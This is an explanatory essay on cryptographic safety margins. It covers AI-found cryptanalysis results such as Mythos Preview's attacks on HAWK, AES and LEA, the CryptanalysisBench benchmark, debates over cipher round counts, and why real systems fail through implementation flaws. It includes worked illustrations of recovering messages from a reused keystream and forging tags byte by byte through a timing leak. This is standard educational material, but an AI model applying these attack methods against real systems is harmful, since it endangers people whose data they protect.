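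The third result is easier to check because the attack is practical to run. LEA is a cipher with 24 rounds, designed for small devices and included in an international standard. The best earlier attack on 13 of its rounds took 2^86 operations and 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview produced an attack on the same 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic's researchers can pick a random key and see whether the attack finds it. They say some keys are harder to recover, and that they haven't yet worked out why or how far the attack extends to 14 rounds.

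| Target | How much of it the attack covers | Improvement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | All of a small challenge version | 2^62 to 2^38 | Runs, and has recovered keys |
| HAWK-512 | All of the proposed version | 2^150 to 2^108 | Mathematical proof and cost estimate |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster | Analysis on paper |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 operations to under an hour | Runs, but full details unpublished |
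| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 decryptions to a practical attack | Reported as practical, but full details unpublished |

### CryptanalysisBench and the results that followed

Anthropic chose which results to announce, so those results don't show how often a language model succeeds. CryptanalysisBench gives a better idea. Fluri and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, assembled 191 tasks, nearly all based on real designs from NIST's competitions. The model gets the source code and has to write a program that breaks the design. A separate computer holds the secret keys and answers only the questions the threat model allows. The program has to succeed again with fresh keys. Where guessing would work half the time, the program has to win at least 17 games out of 20, which a guesser would manage about once in a thousand attempts.

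The five models tested each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 designs that already had a practical attack. Mythos 5, a later relative of Mythos Preview, broke the most. No model broke SIKE, although the method for breaking it has been public since 2022. When the models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program.

The models' success on old designs could come partly from memory. To check this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme with a weakness that cryptanalysts published only in May 2026, after the models' stated training cut-offs. Four of six models recovered the secret in at least one version of the task, and none of those four used the main method from the paper that published the weakness.

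Most of the other 142 designs had no known practical attack. The models broke 14 of them at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited bugs in the reference code and two exploited gaps in the specification. The other two, on SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design itself. SpoC, a lightweight cipher, skips a scrambling step when it encrypts an empty message. An attacker who has one empty message and one short one encrypted can work backwards to the full 128-bit key. Two models found this flaw independently, and apparently nobody who had studied the cipher had noticed it before.

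*Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model* (November 2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, claims several more breaks from the same collection. The company's unreleased model reportedly finds collisions in Waterfall, a former SHA-3 candidate, in 0.045 seconds and in Blender, another candidate, in at most 2.3 seconds. Models in the earlier tests had broken Blender only through a programming bug. MiniMax also claims to have recovered secrets from two post-quantum candidates, LOCKER and ROLLO-I, within seconds.

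These are the company's own claims, but others can easily check attacks that finish in seconds. If the claims are correct, these attacks and the two design flaws from CryptanalysisBench raise the number of candidates with practical attacks from 51 to about 57, or 31 per cent.

### Why symmetric ciphers look safer

The HAWK and AES results each cost about $100,000. The HAWK result is much more damaging, partly because AES has had far more scrutiny and partly because the two kinds of primitive have different requirements.

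In a symmetric cipher such as AES, both sides hold the same key. The designer can combine and repeat any fast operations that someone with the key can undo, until no simple mathematical description of the whole remains. A public-key scheme has to let everyone do a calculation that only the owner of the secret key can reverse. Few known mathematical problems allow this, and these have a lot of structure, which an attacker may also be able to use.

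HAWK's designers chose a number system that makes signing fast and keys small, but that system happens to have the symmetry the attack exploits. Straznickas and Weis show that some related number systems lack this symmetry.

Some of the problems behind post-quantum schemes are also fairly new, and only a small community of specialists has studied them. An AI system that knows the whole literature and tries many combinations of known methods could find a lot there. It would probably find less in AES, where people have already tried the obvious combinations. But this justifies only relative confidence. Cryptanalysts have broken plenty of hash functions, which have no public keys, and we can infer little from $100,000 spent on AES about what a better model or a larger budget could find. Anthropic says that a year earlier its models couldn't break the most basic ciphers.

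Governments and companies are still choosing and installing post-quantum algorithms, so a flaw found now does much less damage than one found after billions of devices depend on them.

### Survivors and newcomers

The competition record gives a rough idea of how far to trust a new design. In the three competitions after AES, 24 losing candidates got past the second round, and two of them (8 per cent), SIKE and Rainbow, now have published practical attacks. So do 49 of the other 159 designs in the collection (31 per cent). This comparison makes the competition's review look somewhat more effective than it is, because NIST drops candidates when people break them. SIKE and Rainbow are the more informative cases, since NIST had kept them after years of review.

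We should therefore expect a new primitive to fail, or at least to need repairs, even when experts designed it and supplied a proof. Years of survival justify more confidence if many people were attacking the design throughout. Rainbow lasted 17 years, but AES has probably had more attention in most of its years than Rainbow had in all of them. The way attacks have progressed also matters. Attacks on AES have become faster but don't break more rounds. MD5 and SHA-1 weakened in public for years before anyone could exploit them, whereas SIKE was broken without any such gradual decline.

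Engineers already allow for this difference. When browsers adopted the post-quantum key exchange ML-KEM, most of them combined it with the older X25519, so an attacker has to break both. Few people see a need to pair AES with a second cipher.

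## Are the safety margins too large, and do they survive where they are expensive?

We would expect designers to be wasteful with safety margins that take almost no resources and to start trimming those that take a lot. People who think ciphers have too many rounds have collected evidence on whether designers are wasteful, and designers working under tight resource limits have supplied some on whether they trim.

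### The case for fewer rounds

The number of rounds in a standard almost never changes after publication. Aumasson's *Too Much Crypto* argues that it should. Designers who enter a competition set the number high because they don't want their cipher to be broken, and this caution makes sense while few outsiders have studied the design. Over the next ten or twenty years, cryptanalysts learn how many rounds their attacks can break, but the standard keeps the rounds that turned out to be unnecessary. Aumasson suspects that the people who know enough to propose removing them have no incentive to make cryptography faster.

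He assumes that beyond some number of rounds, adding more to a soundly designed primitive slows it down without making it more secure. Nobody can calculate that number, so he estimated it from the record of attacks for AES, ChaCha and the hash functions BLAKE2, which he helped design, and SHA-3, which NIST chose by competition as an alternative to SHA-256 and its relatives. The table lists his proposed round numbers beside the attacks. The ChaCha attacks are updated from *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

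| Primitive | Rounds specified | Rounds proposed | Speed-up | How far attacks reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 9 | 1.1× | 7 rounds, 2^99 operations (before Anthropic's 2026 speed-up) |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 8 | 1.5× | 2.75 rounds, for finding an input with a given fingerprint |
| ChaCha | 20 | 8 | 2.5× | 7 rounds, 2^142 operations; 7.5 rounds, 2^242 |
| SHA-3 | 24 | 10 | 2.4× | 5 rounds, practical collisions |

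Aumasson (2025), in *6 years after too much crypto*, reported that nobody had broken any of the four proposed shortened versions. He also conceded that dropping a round of AES would bring no meaningful gain because processors already run it so fast, which is why the spare round remains.

Some of his proposals fall short of the academic standard. His own survey lists a method that distinguishes 8.5 rounds of BLAKE2b's core from a random function in 2^474 operations, and he proposes only eight rounds. He considers such results irrelevant to the hash function's security, and he is probably right, but a cryptographer who applied the usual definition strictly would object.

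The 2020 version of the paper also understates the danger of a 2^100 attack on AES-128. Its example assumes ten billion processor cores, each testing ten billion keys a second, and an attacker who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of success. Aumasson says the attack, which would take about 2^80 tests, would need more than twelve thousand years. But the cores would perform 10^20 tests a second, and 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24, so they would need about twelve thousand seconds, or under three and a half hours. Nobody has such a machine, but the difference between 100 bits and 128 matters more than his example implies.

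### How Keccak went from 18 rounds to 24

SHA-3 has the widest margin of the four, and Aumasson is partly responsible for it. The designers of its core scrambler, Keccak-f, submitted it to NIST with 18 rounds. Aumasson and Meier, in *Zero-sum distinguishers for reduced Keccak-f*, then showed how to construct a set of inputs that cancel out when combined bit by bit, and whose outputs cancel out too. The formulas for one round of Keccak-f multiply at most two bits together, so they have degree 2, and the formulas for n rounds have degree at most 2^n. The outputs of a low-degree formula always cancel over a large enough structured set of inputs. By starting in the middle and calculating in both directions, Aumasson and Meier covered 9 rounds in practice and 16 in theory, though the 16-round version needs about 2^1024 inputs.

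They wrote that this did not seem to affect Keccak's security. Keccak's designers also thought that nobody could exploit it, but they still raised the number of rounds to 24. The Keccak Team's *Keccak parameter changes for round 2* (2009) explains that the designers wanted a scrambler with no structural flaw of any kind, and that 18 rounds would have left a margin of only two. Aumasson's 2025 review describes the 2^1024 attack as covering 18 rounds, but a later extension by Christina Boura and Anne Canteaut was the first to reach 18.

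eHash's *Difference between revisions of "Keccak"*, from an online catalogue of attacks on hash functions, lists a later attack by Duan and Lai on all 24 rounds, with a complexity of 2^1579. Taken literally, the designers' criterion called for more rounds, but nobody added them. The six rounds the designers had already added make every SHA-3 computation take a third longer.

Keccak's designers now recommend fewer than its original 24 rounds. Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2025) recall thinking during the competition that 24 was too many, but they wanted their candidate to withstand any foreseeable attack in case SHA-256's family fell. *KangarooTwelve and TurboSHAKE* (Viguier, Wong and colleagues, October 2025) presents 12-round versions that run about twice as fast. These versions leave the round itself unchanged, and cryptanalysts had always worked on shortened versions of Keccak, so their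 17 years of results apply equally to the new functions. They would have had to start again if the round had been redesigned.

The document, RFC 9861, is informational and doesn't replace the SHA-3 standard, although one of its five authors works at NIST. The security firm zkSecurity, which employs another of the authors, argues NIST chose large parameters so the standard would look beyond criticism. Aumasson likewise thinks Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance made people more cautious, and extra rounds were an easy way to reassure them.

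### Arguments for keeping the margin

Other cryptographers have wanted more rounds, even for AES. Schneier (2009), in *Another New AES Attack*, proposed 16 rounds for AES-128, 20 for AES-192 and 28 for AES-256 after cryptanalysts found new attacks on AES-256. His rule was that if an attack reaches n rounds, the full design should have 2n or 3n. The new attacks depended on related keys and didn't extend to AES-128, but they showed that the margin was smaller than people had believed. He repeated the advice in *New Attack on AES* (2011).

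Under Schneier's rule, AES-128 and ChaCha should each have 14 to 21 rounds, because attacks reach seven rounds of both. AES-128 therefore has too few rounds, ChaCha20 has enough, and ChaCha8 has far too few. SHA-3 needs only 10 to 15, because practical attacks reach five rounds, so the rule supports Aumasson on SHA-3. NIST never adopted Schneier's numbers, which would have made AES-128 60 per cent slower, and no AES user is so far known to have been harmed by the smaller number of rounds.

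Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, recommends using all 20 of its rounds. Bernstein (2018) asked whether cryptographers hadn't learned "to stop cutting things so close" after DES, 512-bit RSA keys, SHA-1 and Sweet32, an attack on ciphers that encrypt only 64 bits at a time. None of these is a clear case of too few rounds, since DES and 512-bit RSA had short keys, Sweet32 exploits small blocks, and SHA-1 had a weak design. They are better evidence for generous key and block sizes, though each shows what can happen to a design that is only just strong enough.

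Bernstein also pointed out that it is hard to find an application in which ChaCha20 is too slow for generating random numbers. In a March 2025 post he still recommended 20 rounds, except where speed forces a designer to use 12 or 8. So he and Aumasson disagree partly about whether designers should have to justify including each extra round, as Aumasson wants, or leaving it out.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians known for criticizing security proofs, take a position close to Bernstein's. According to Security Innovation, a company that was promoting its own encryption scheme at the time, they advise designers to include seemingly unnecessary protections unless resources are really tight. Their reason is that the threat model may be wrong or incomplete, so extra protection can be useful even when nobody can name the attack it guards against.

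Aumasson replies that people can ask "what if someone finds a better attack?" about any number of rounds, so the question doesn't help a designer decide where to stop. He's right, but if extra rounds take little computation, a designer can keep adding them until the extra computation begins to matter. He needs a good forecast of future attacks only if he wants to use as few rounds as possible, and such forecasts can be wrong. Keccak's designers tried four rounds in one part of a fast encryption scheme called Kravatte and six in the rest. Cryptanalysts then found attacks on it that took less work than expected, although Aumasson doubts that they amount to breaks.

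### The fall of the ChaCha7 attack

Newer attacks on ChaCha have tested Aumasson's own forecast. The best attack on seven rounds took 2^248 operations in 2008 and 2^238 in 2016. In the slides for a 2020 talk, Aumasson summarised such records as "Attacks don't really get better". *Revamped Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis on Reduced Round ChaCha* soon brought the figure down to 2^222, and *Boosting Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha7 with MILP* to 2^207. By November 2025 it was 2^148, and in September 2026 Wang and colleagues published an attack that takes 2^142.

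The best attack on seven-round ChaCha became about a thousand times faster in the first eight years and another 2^90 times faster in the next nine. An engineer who chose seven rounds in 2016 because the best attack was far out of reach would have lost more than a third of the bits of security he was counting on. The attack on 7.5 rounds also leaves ChaCha8 a margin of only half a round by the academic standard.

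Aumasson can cite the same numbers to defend his proposal, which was for eight rounds, not seven. After all that work, nobody has published an attack on eight rounds, and the 2^148 attack needs about 2^126 blocks of data, which no one could ever collect. The proposal has survived a much harder test than he expected. The result refutes his forecast that attacks would level off, but his estimate of how many rounds are enough still stands.

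Six rounds leave a smaller safety margin. The best attack used to take 2^127 operations and now takes 2^57, which is practical, but it needs two exbibytes of data encrypted under conditions the attacker controls. Aumasson says this is more than all the large cloud companies store, which can't be right, because by his own earlier estimate the hard drives shipped in 2016 alone held about 2,000 times as much. The attacker's main difficulty is getting someone to encrypt that much data for him.

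Published estimates of the computation an attack needs are also less exact than they look. Tezcan, Leander and Hadipour (2025), in *Cryptanalysis*, used graphics processors to test attacks on ChaCha, Ascon and Serpent that others had analysed mostly on paper, and corrected several results.

### Hash functions for zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. Some blockchains use related proofs to confirm thousands of transactions at once. The prover turns the computation into equations over very large numbers, and the work grows with the number of multiplications. SHA-256, which mostly shuffles and combines single bits, needs more than 25,000 of these equations for one block of input.

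Poseidon, a hash function that Lorenzo Grassi, Dmitry Khovratovich and colleagues published in 2021, needs about a hundredth as many multiplications. It works directly on large numbers and scrambles them by raising each to a power, usually the fifth, which takes three multiplications. One common version works on three numbers. Eight "full" rounds raise all three to the fifth power, and 57 "partial" rounds raise only one, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 + 57 × 3 = 243 multiplications.

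The designers worked out how many rounds would resist the attacks they knew, then added two full rounds and 7.5 per cent more partial ones. Without that margin there would be 6 full and 53 partial rounds, which take 213 multiplications. The margin increases the number of multiplications by about 14 per cent. ChaCha20, by comparison, has almost three times as many rounds as the best attack on whole rounds can break.

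Doubling the number of rounds in a web server's cipher would barely slow the server. But a prover may spend much of its time on hashing, so doubling Poseidon's rounds could nearly double the time it takes to produce a proof.

These functions use simple algebra to reduce the prover's computation, but this also gives an attacker simple equations to solve. In 2025 two teams used the Graeffe transform, a nineteenth-century method for finding the roots of polynomials, to solve challenges that the Ethereum Foundation had set on weakened versions of Poseidon. Those attacks did not extend to the full version. Attacks on some rival functions have gone further. In 2024 Augustin Bariant and colleagues challenged the security of full versions of Griffin, Arion and Anemoi, and solved the central problem for seven of Griffin's ten rounds in under four hours on a single processor core.

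Aumasson suggests 10-round SHA-3 for these proofs instead. It would still need far more equations than Poseidon, but it has had many more years of scrutiny.

### Ciphers for small devices

In 2018 Google engineers wanted to encrypt storage on cheap phones whose processors have no AES instructions. Android had let manufacturers leave encryption off on the slowest devices, so manufacturers might not encrypt if the cipher was too slow. When Google proposed adding a 12-round version of ChaCha to the Linux kernel, Donenfeld (2018), writing in the mailing-list thread *crypto*, called it "a bit of a step backwards", though probably still secure. Neves replied that every attack seemed to stall at eight rounds, and that 12 rounds still left a somewhat better margin than AES has. Google went ahead with 12 rounds. With 20, the ChaCha part of the work would have taken two-thirds longer.

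Sensors, smart cards and medical implants have even less power to spare. NIST ran a competition for algorithms suited to them, chose a family called Ascon in 2023 and published the standard in 2025. An extra round takes time and energy, though it needs hardly any extra circuitry because the chip can reuse the same circuit. Ascon's encryption scheme therefore runs 12 rounds at the start and end, where the secret key enters, and eight for each block of data in between. Running 12 throughout would increase the time and energy needed to encrypt a long message by about half.

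Despite the savings, Ascon's margin at the start is not thin. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Implementations, Attacks, and Countermeasures* (2023) describes key-recovery attacks on seven of the 12 rounds, which leaves a margin of five, compared with three of ten for AES-128. It also reports that the work needed to tell eight rounds of Ascon's scrambler from a random one fell from 2^130 to 2^46. Like the results on Keccak, this doesn't reveal a key, but it shows how quickly weaker kinds of attack can improve.

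Ascon's encryption scheme offers only a 128-bit key, with no 256-bit version. NIST asked candidates to withstand attacks of 2^112 operations, fewer than the 2^128 needed to try every such key. Some earlier designs had much smaller safety margins. PRESENT, a 2007 cipher for very small chips, allows an 80-bit key, which is well within reach of a search on the scale of Bitcoin mining. Cryptanalysts have also found theoretical attacks on 28 of its 31 rounds.

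### Post-quantum signatures

For signatures, the main drawback of a larger safety margin is size. NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, while SLH-DSA relies only on the strength of a hash function. Cryptographers have more confidence in hash functions, so SLH-DSA is the more conservative choice.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
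|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, in use today | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 | 17,088 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 |

Suppose that opening a web connection involves five signatures and two public keys, counting those that certify the website. Together they take up 448 bytes with ECDSA, about 15 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44, and about 39 kilobytes with SLH-DSA-128s. SLH-DSA-128s also needs about two million hash computations to produce one signature. SLH-DSA-128f signs about twenty times faster, but its signatures are more than twice as long.

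NIST made ML-DSA the main signature standard and SLH-DSA a backup in case someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA. Most users will rely on ML-DSA, which rests on a less conservative assumption, because SLH-DSA's signatures are more than three times as large. HAWK's designers faced a similar tradeoff, since they could have repaired their scheme only by giving up its small keys.

Moving from the smallest version of ML-DSA to ML-DSA-87 enormously increases an attacker's work, while keys and signatures grow to slightly less than twice the size. NIST places ML-DSA-87 in the same security category as AES-256, and the US National Security Agency requires it for national security systems. The attacker's work still grows much faster than the burden on users, but that burden is higher to begin with because even the smallest version has large keys and signatures.

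NIST has also looked for ways to shrink SLH-DSA signatures without weakening the scheme's assumptions. An SLH-DSA key contains a huge tree of smaller keys, each safe to use only a few times. The standard allows up to 2^64 signatures under one key, which would take nearly 600 years to produce at a billion signatures a second. A company that signs software updates may need only a few thousand. NIST has therefore proposed versions limited to 2^24 signatures, about 17 million, which would roughly halve the size of signatures at the 128-bit security level. Users would then have to keep count, so some of the protection would depend on how people operate the algorithm rather than on the algorithm itself.

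### Does the standard weaken as strength gets dearer?

ChaCha and Keccak offer the fairest comparison, because each keeps the same basic design while the resources needed to run it vary. ChaCha has 20 rounds in web traffic and 12 on slow phones. Keccak has 24 rounds in NIST's standard and 12 in the versions for people who need speed. Both have smaller margins where users would notice the slowdown. The other cases mostly fit this pattern. Designers of resource-intensive primitives still aim for about 128 bits of security, but they add a smaller margin, accept newer assumptions or limit how often a key can be used.

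AES fits this pattern less well, since it takes very little computing time today and has a smaller share of spare rounds than Ascon. But its designers chose the number of rounds in the 1990s, when processors had no AES instructions and speed on smart cards counted in the competition. The margin may reflect how much computing time each round took then.

The primitives in these cases differ in more than how much computation each extra round takes, so the cases can't isolate its effect. Poseidon's rivals had thin margins, but they were also new and had unusually simple algebra, and more rounds might not have protected a design with a deeper flaw. The percentage of spare rounds is also only a rough measure of margin, because one round of AES scrambles data much more than one partial round of Poseidon. Nobody is known to have lost data because Google chose 12 rounds instead of 20, so the record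 doesn't show whether the thinner margins are too thin.

All of these designers could also still get more strength by accepting a longer signature or a slower proof, which is inconvenient but possible. The cases therefore provide little evidence about a component for which no known design meets the standard, however large or slow it is allowed to be.

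## Why does a strong cipher not make a strong system?

More rounds help only against attacks that target the cipher. People often credit Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key scheme, with the remark that cryptography is bypassed, not penetrated. Someone who wants to read another person's mail can steal the key, guess the password, exploit a bug in the mail program or trick the recipient into forwarding the message, and a longer key makes none of these harder. According to Herley and van Oorschot in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Shamir called computer security outside cryptography "a mess" when he accepted the 2002 Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

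Some bypasses happen far from the cipher. Others happen in the few lines of code that call it.

### Two messages under one keystream

TLS usually uses AES or ChaCha20 to produce a keystream, a long string of random-looking bytes computed from the key and a number called a nonce. The sender combines each byte of the message with a byte of keystream using "exclusive or" (XOR), which compares two bytes bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The receiver XORs the result with the same keystream to recover the message. The nonce can be public, but the sender must never use it twice with one key, because the same key and nonce give the same keystream.

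Suppose a bank's program makes that mistake when it sends the answers REJECT and ACCEPT to two loan applicants. Each pair of characters below is one byte in hexadecimal.

| | Bytes |
|---|---|
| First message (REJECT) | 52 45 4A 45 43 54 |
| Second message (ACCEPT) | 41 43 43 45 50 54 |
| Keystream used for both | 9F 3C A1 07 E8 5B |
| First ciphertext | CD 79 EB 42 AB 0F |
| Second ciphertext | DE 7F E2 42 B8 0F |
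| XOR of the two ciphertexts | 13 06 09 00 13 00 |
| XOR of the two messages | 13 06 09 00 13 00 |

The last two rows are the same because the keystream cancels out:

(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper who has only the two ciphertexts can therefore calculate the XOR of the messages. The zeros show that the messages have the same letter in the fourth and sixth positions. He can then guess one message and XOR it with the last row. Guessing ACCEPT gives REJECT, while a wrong guess such as CANCEL gives PGGCVL. He still doesn't know which applicant got which answer, since the XOR is the same either way. But if one applicant tells him, he can XOR that applicant's message with its ciphertext to get the keystream, and read anything else the bank encrypted with it.

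The attacker did a few XORs and never tried a key, so AES-256 would have protected the bank no better than AES-128. Cryptographers don't count this as a break of the cipher, because the rules for using it forbid repeating a nonce.

A system can fail even when its cipher offers perfect secrecy. In the 1940s, Soviet agencies encrypted telegrams with one-time pads, random keys as long as the messages, which meet Shannon's condition if each key is used only once. But the manufacturer had printed some pages twice, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 telegrams.

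### Attacks outside the threat model

Under the usual threat model for a cipher, the attacker can choose an enormous number of messages but sees only messages and ciphertexts. A real device can also leak information through its running time, power use and radiation, which are called side channels. *Risks of Relying on Cryptography* (Communications of the ACM) describes how cryptanalysts have used side channels to break smart cards, and have broken others by causing faults while the card was computing.

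Ordinary code can leak secrets through timing. Suppose a server checks the 16-byte tag that protects a message against tampering. It compares the received tag with the correct one a byte at a time and stops at the first difference, so a forged tag with the right first byte takes slightly longer to reject. The attacker tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest to reject, and moves on to the second. He needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas blind guessing could take 2^128. On a noisy network he may have to repeat each guess thousands of times, which is still very little work.

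The programmer can fix this by always comparing all 16 bytes. Designers of primitives can help too. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) points to Ed25519, a signature scheme whose steps and memory lookups don't depend on the secret key. But a cipher's specification normally defines its output and leaves the running time to whoever writes the code.

Threat models also assume that users pick keys at random. Computers usually generate keys by stretching a short random "seed". Lazar and colleagues found programs that used the current time, or even a constant, as the seed. If a program uses the time in seconds and the attacker knows the day, there are only 86,400 possible seeds, so a 128-bit key has about 16 bits of security.

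Programmers can also apply a sound cipher in the wrong way. The simplest way to use AES, called ECB mode, encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical message blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks and an eavesdropper can see which blocks repeat. In one survey that Lazar and colleagues cite, 65 per cent of the Android apps that used cryptography used ECB mode, the default.

The Communications of the ACM columnist once told a US National Security Agency employee that a particularly sneaky attack was cheating. The employee looked at him in disbelief. Academic cryptanalysts need agreed rules so they can compare results, but a thief doesn't have to follow them.

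### How often is the cipher to blame?

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gave one of the first detailed answers. Anderson investigated thefts from cash machines, whose PINs the banks protected with encryption, and found that the thieves had rarely attacked the encryption. Some watched a customer type a PIN, picked up the discarded receipt, which at some banks showed the full account number, and copied that number onto a blank card. Others worked for the bank. Anderson concluded that most of the frauds came from mistakes in implementation and management, and that designers had used the wrong threat model.

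He could study only the cases he knew about. As Schneier complained a few years later, banks usually covered up such breaches, whereas airline accident records are public.

Public lists of software flaws later made it possible to count cryptographic flaws. The best known is the CVE list, which gives each reported flaw a number. Lazar and colleagues took the 337 entries from January 2011 to May 2014 labeled "Cryptographic Issues". They excluded 68 that didn't undermine the cryptography or had too little detail, and sorted the other 269.

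Individual applications accounted for 223 of these flaws (83 per cent). Their programmers had misused a cryptographic library or forgotten to encrypt something. The other 46 (17 per cent) were in the libraries, with 39 in protocol code and seven in the code for primitives. Even those seven were programming mistakes, such as leaking secrets through timing or accepting keys that experts knew to be weak.

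In 37 cases (14 per cent), the primitives themselves were weak because the software still used an obsolete algorithm such as DES or MD5. Cryptographers had been warning about these algorithms for years.

These figures don't measure how likely AES is to fail, because the CVE list records mistakes in software and a new mathematical attack might never appear there. They also count a flaw in an obscure app the same as one that affects a billion phones. One of the 269 was Apple's "goto" bug. When an iPhone or Mac checked a server's signature, the code ran several steps, each followed by an instruction to jump to the end if that step failed. Someone had accidentally repeated one of the jumps without its condition, so the code always skipped the final check and reported success. For more than a year, an attacker on the network could impersonate almost any website to these devices.

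*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) looked only at cryptographic libraries. It covered 312 flaws in eight libraries, all published in the US government's vulnerability database between 2010 and 2020. Nearly half were in OpenSSL, the most widely used of the eight. Only 27.2 per cent of the flaws with a recorded type were cryptographic, while 37.2 per cent were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. Heartbleed, which let attackers read the private memory of web servers in 2014, was a memory error.

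Cryptographic mistakes were rarer still among the most severe flaws. Blessing and colleagues count two, which is under 4 per cent of the total whether that is 64 or 56 (they give both figures). On a newer severity scale, 11 of the 99 most severe flaws were cryptographic.

*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), a later version of the study, covers all widely used libraries and reports that memory errors caused or worsened 48.4 per cent of the flaws in those written in C and C++. Across all the libraries, 27.5 per cent of the flaws were mistakes in cryptographic design or implementation and 19.4 per cent were side channels. Side channels made up only 6 per cent of Lazar's sample, probably because most of his cases were in applications, where programmers make cruder mistakes.

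Misuse has remained common. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) analysed 936 open-source Java applications and found that 88.1 per cent failed to use cryptographic libraries securely, though an attacker can't necessarily exploit every one of the insecure applications.

Language models now find such flaws too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, in code for TLS, AES-GCM and SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote computers). All of them came from implementation mistakes, and some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. Outsiders couldn't check most of this at the time, because the company withheld the details until the libraries' maintainers had fixed the code. It published SHA-3 fingerprints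 of its reports so that it could later prove it had written them by then. Semgrep's *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), by someone who reads security advisories for a living, describes the same pattern, in which the mathematics is sound but the code skips checks.

The same model's attack on seven rounds of AES cost about $100,000 and endangered nobody. The model's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems. The worst was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections.

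### Why a system is harder to pin down

A few pages of mathematics define exactly what AES must output for every key and message, but often nobody has written down what a whole system should do in every case. For example, a bank customer who has lost her phone may ask the help desk to reset her password. A rule strict enough to keep thieves out also locks out honest customers, and the bank's fraud and customer-service teams may want different rules.

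Carlini and colleagues define a logic bug as a gap between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. Tools that detect crashes miss these bugs because the program never does anything obviously forbidden. A reviewer has to know what the program was supposed to do to notice one.

Programmers make mistakes even with a complete specification. The official test passwords for one password-hashing program based on the cipher Blowfish contained only characters such as English letters and digits, so they did not expose a bug in how the program handled other characters. When a password contained an accented letter, the program could treat the letter's byte as a negative number and wipe out up to three of the characters before it, which made the password easier to crack. Lazar and colleagues list similar bugs from 1996, 2011 and 2012.

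Systems also keep changing. AES has stayed the same since 2001, while four major versions of OpenSSL released between 2005 and 2015 each added about 20,000 lines of code. Blessing and colleagues found about one known flaw for every thousand lines added. They also report a correlation of 0.8 between the size of a release and the number of flaws it introduced. However, the correlation calculated from their figures for the four releases is only 0.4, and four releases are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

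After Heartbleed, Google made its own copy of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, and deleted about 70 per cent of the code. Of 59 flaws later found in OpenSSL, 24 (41 per cent) were absent from BoringSSL. Removing code helped, but most of the flaws were in the code Google needed to keep.

A change in one place can also make old code elsewhere dangerous. In 2003 a programmer on the video software FFmpeg chose a number to mean "empty" that could, in principle, also be a real value. This did no harm until someone reorganised the code in 2010. Reviewers and automated tests missed the resulting flaw for 16 years, until Mythos Preview found it. A careful review of FFmpeg in 2009 would therefore have been little evidence that it was safe in 2011.

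A system can also be insecure because one part was designed with a wrong assumption about another. Many server programs copy themselves to handle each new connection. The copy includes the state of the random-number generator, so unless the programmer adds fresh randomness, both copies produce the same "random" numbers. Two widely used security programs, stunnel and libssh, had this flaw. The generator works correctly in a single program, and the operating system is supposed to make an exact copy, but together they can give two users the same secret.

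In another case, a volunteer who maintained OpenSSL for the Debian operating system changed its code to silence warnings from a tool that looks for programming errors. The tool had flagged code that read memory before anything was stored there. This is normally a mistake, but here it was deliberate, meant to gather extra randomness. After the change, Debian computers could generate only about 32,000 different keys of each type and size.

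Engineers may know a system's assumptions and still disagree about whether to rely on them. *Crypto best practices* (Senderek, 2017) replies to Peter Gutmann, who writes cryptographic software for harsh environments and will give up a little security to make it more robust. Gutmann complained that many of his colleagues aim for theoretical perfection, assuming that hardware, software and developers never fail. Keystream encryption is a good example of his concern, because it works very well if every nonce is new, but one repeat can ruin it.

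### No unit for the security of a system

A cipher's strength can be measured in bits, but the security of a whole system has no comparable unit. In *A Survey on Security Metrics*, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) credit cryptographers with "great success" in measuring primitives, but find that measures for whole systems lag far behind. American research bodies listed this as a hard problem in 1999, 2005, 2011 and 2015.

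The mathematics of cryptographic primitives assumes that keys stay secret. Pendleton and colleagues therefore class a stolen key as a failure of the system, whether Heartbleed leaked it or a bad random-number generator produced it. A full measure of a system's security would have to include the chance of such a leak and the chance that an employee sells his password.

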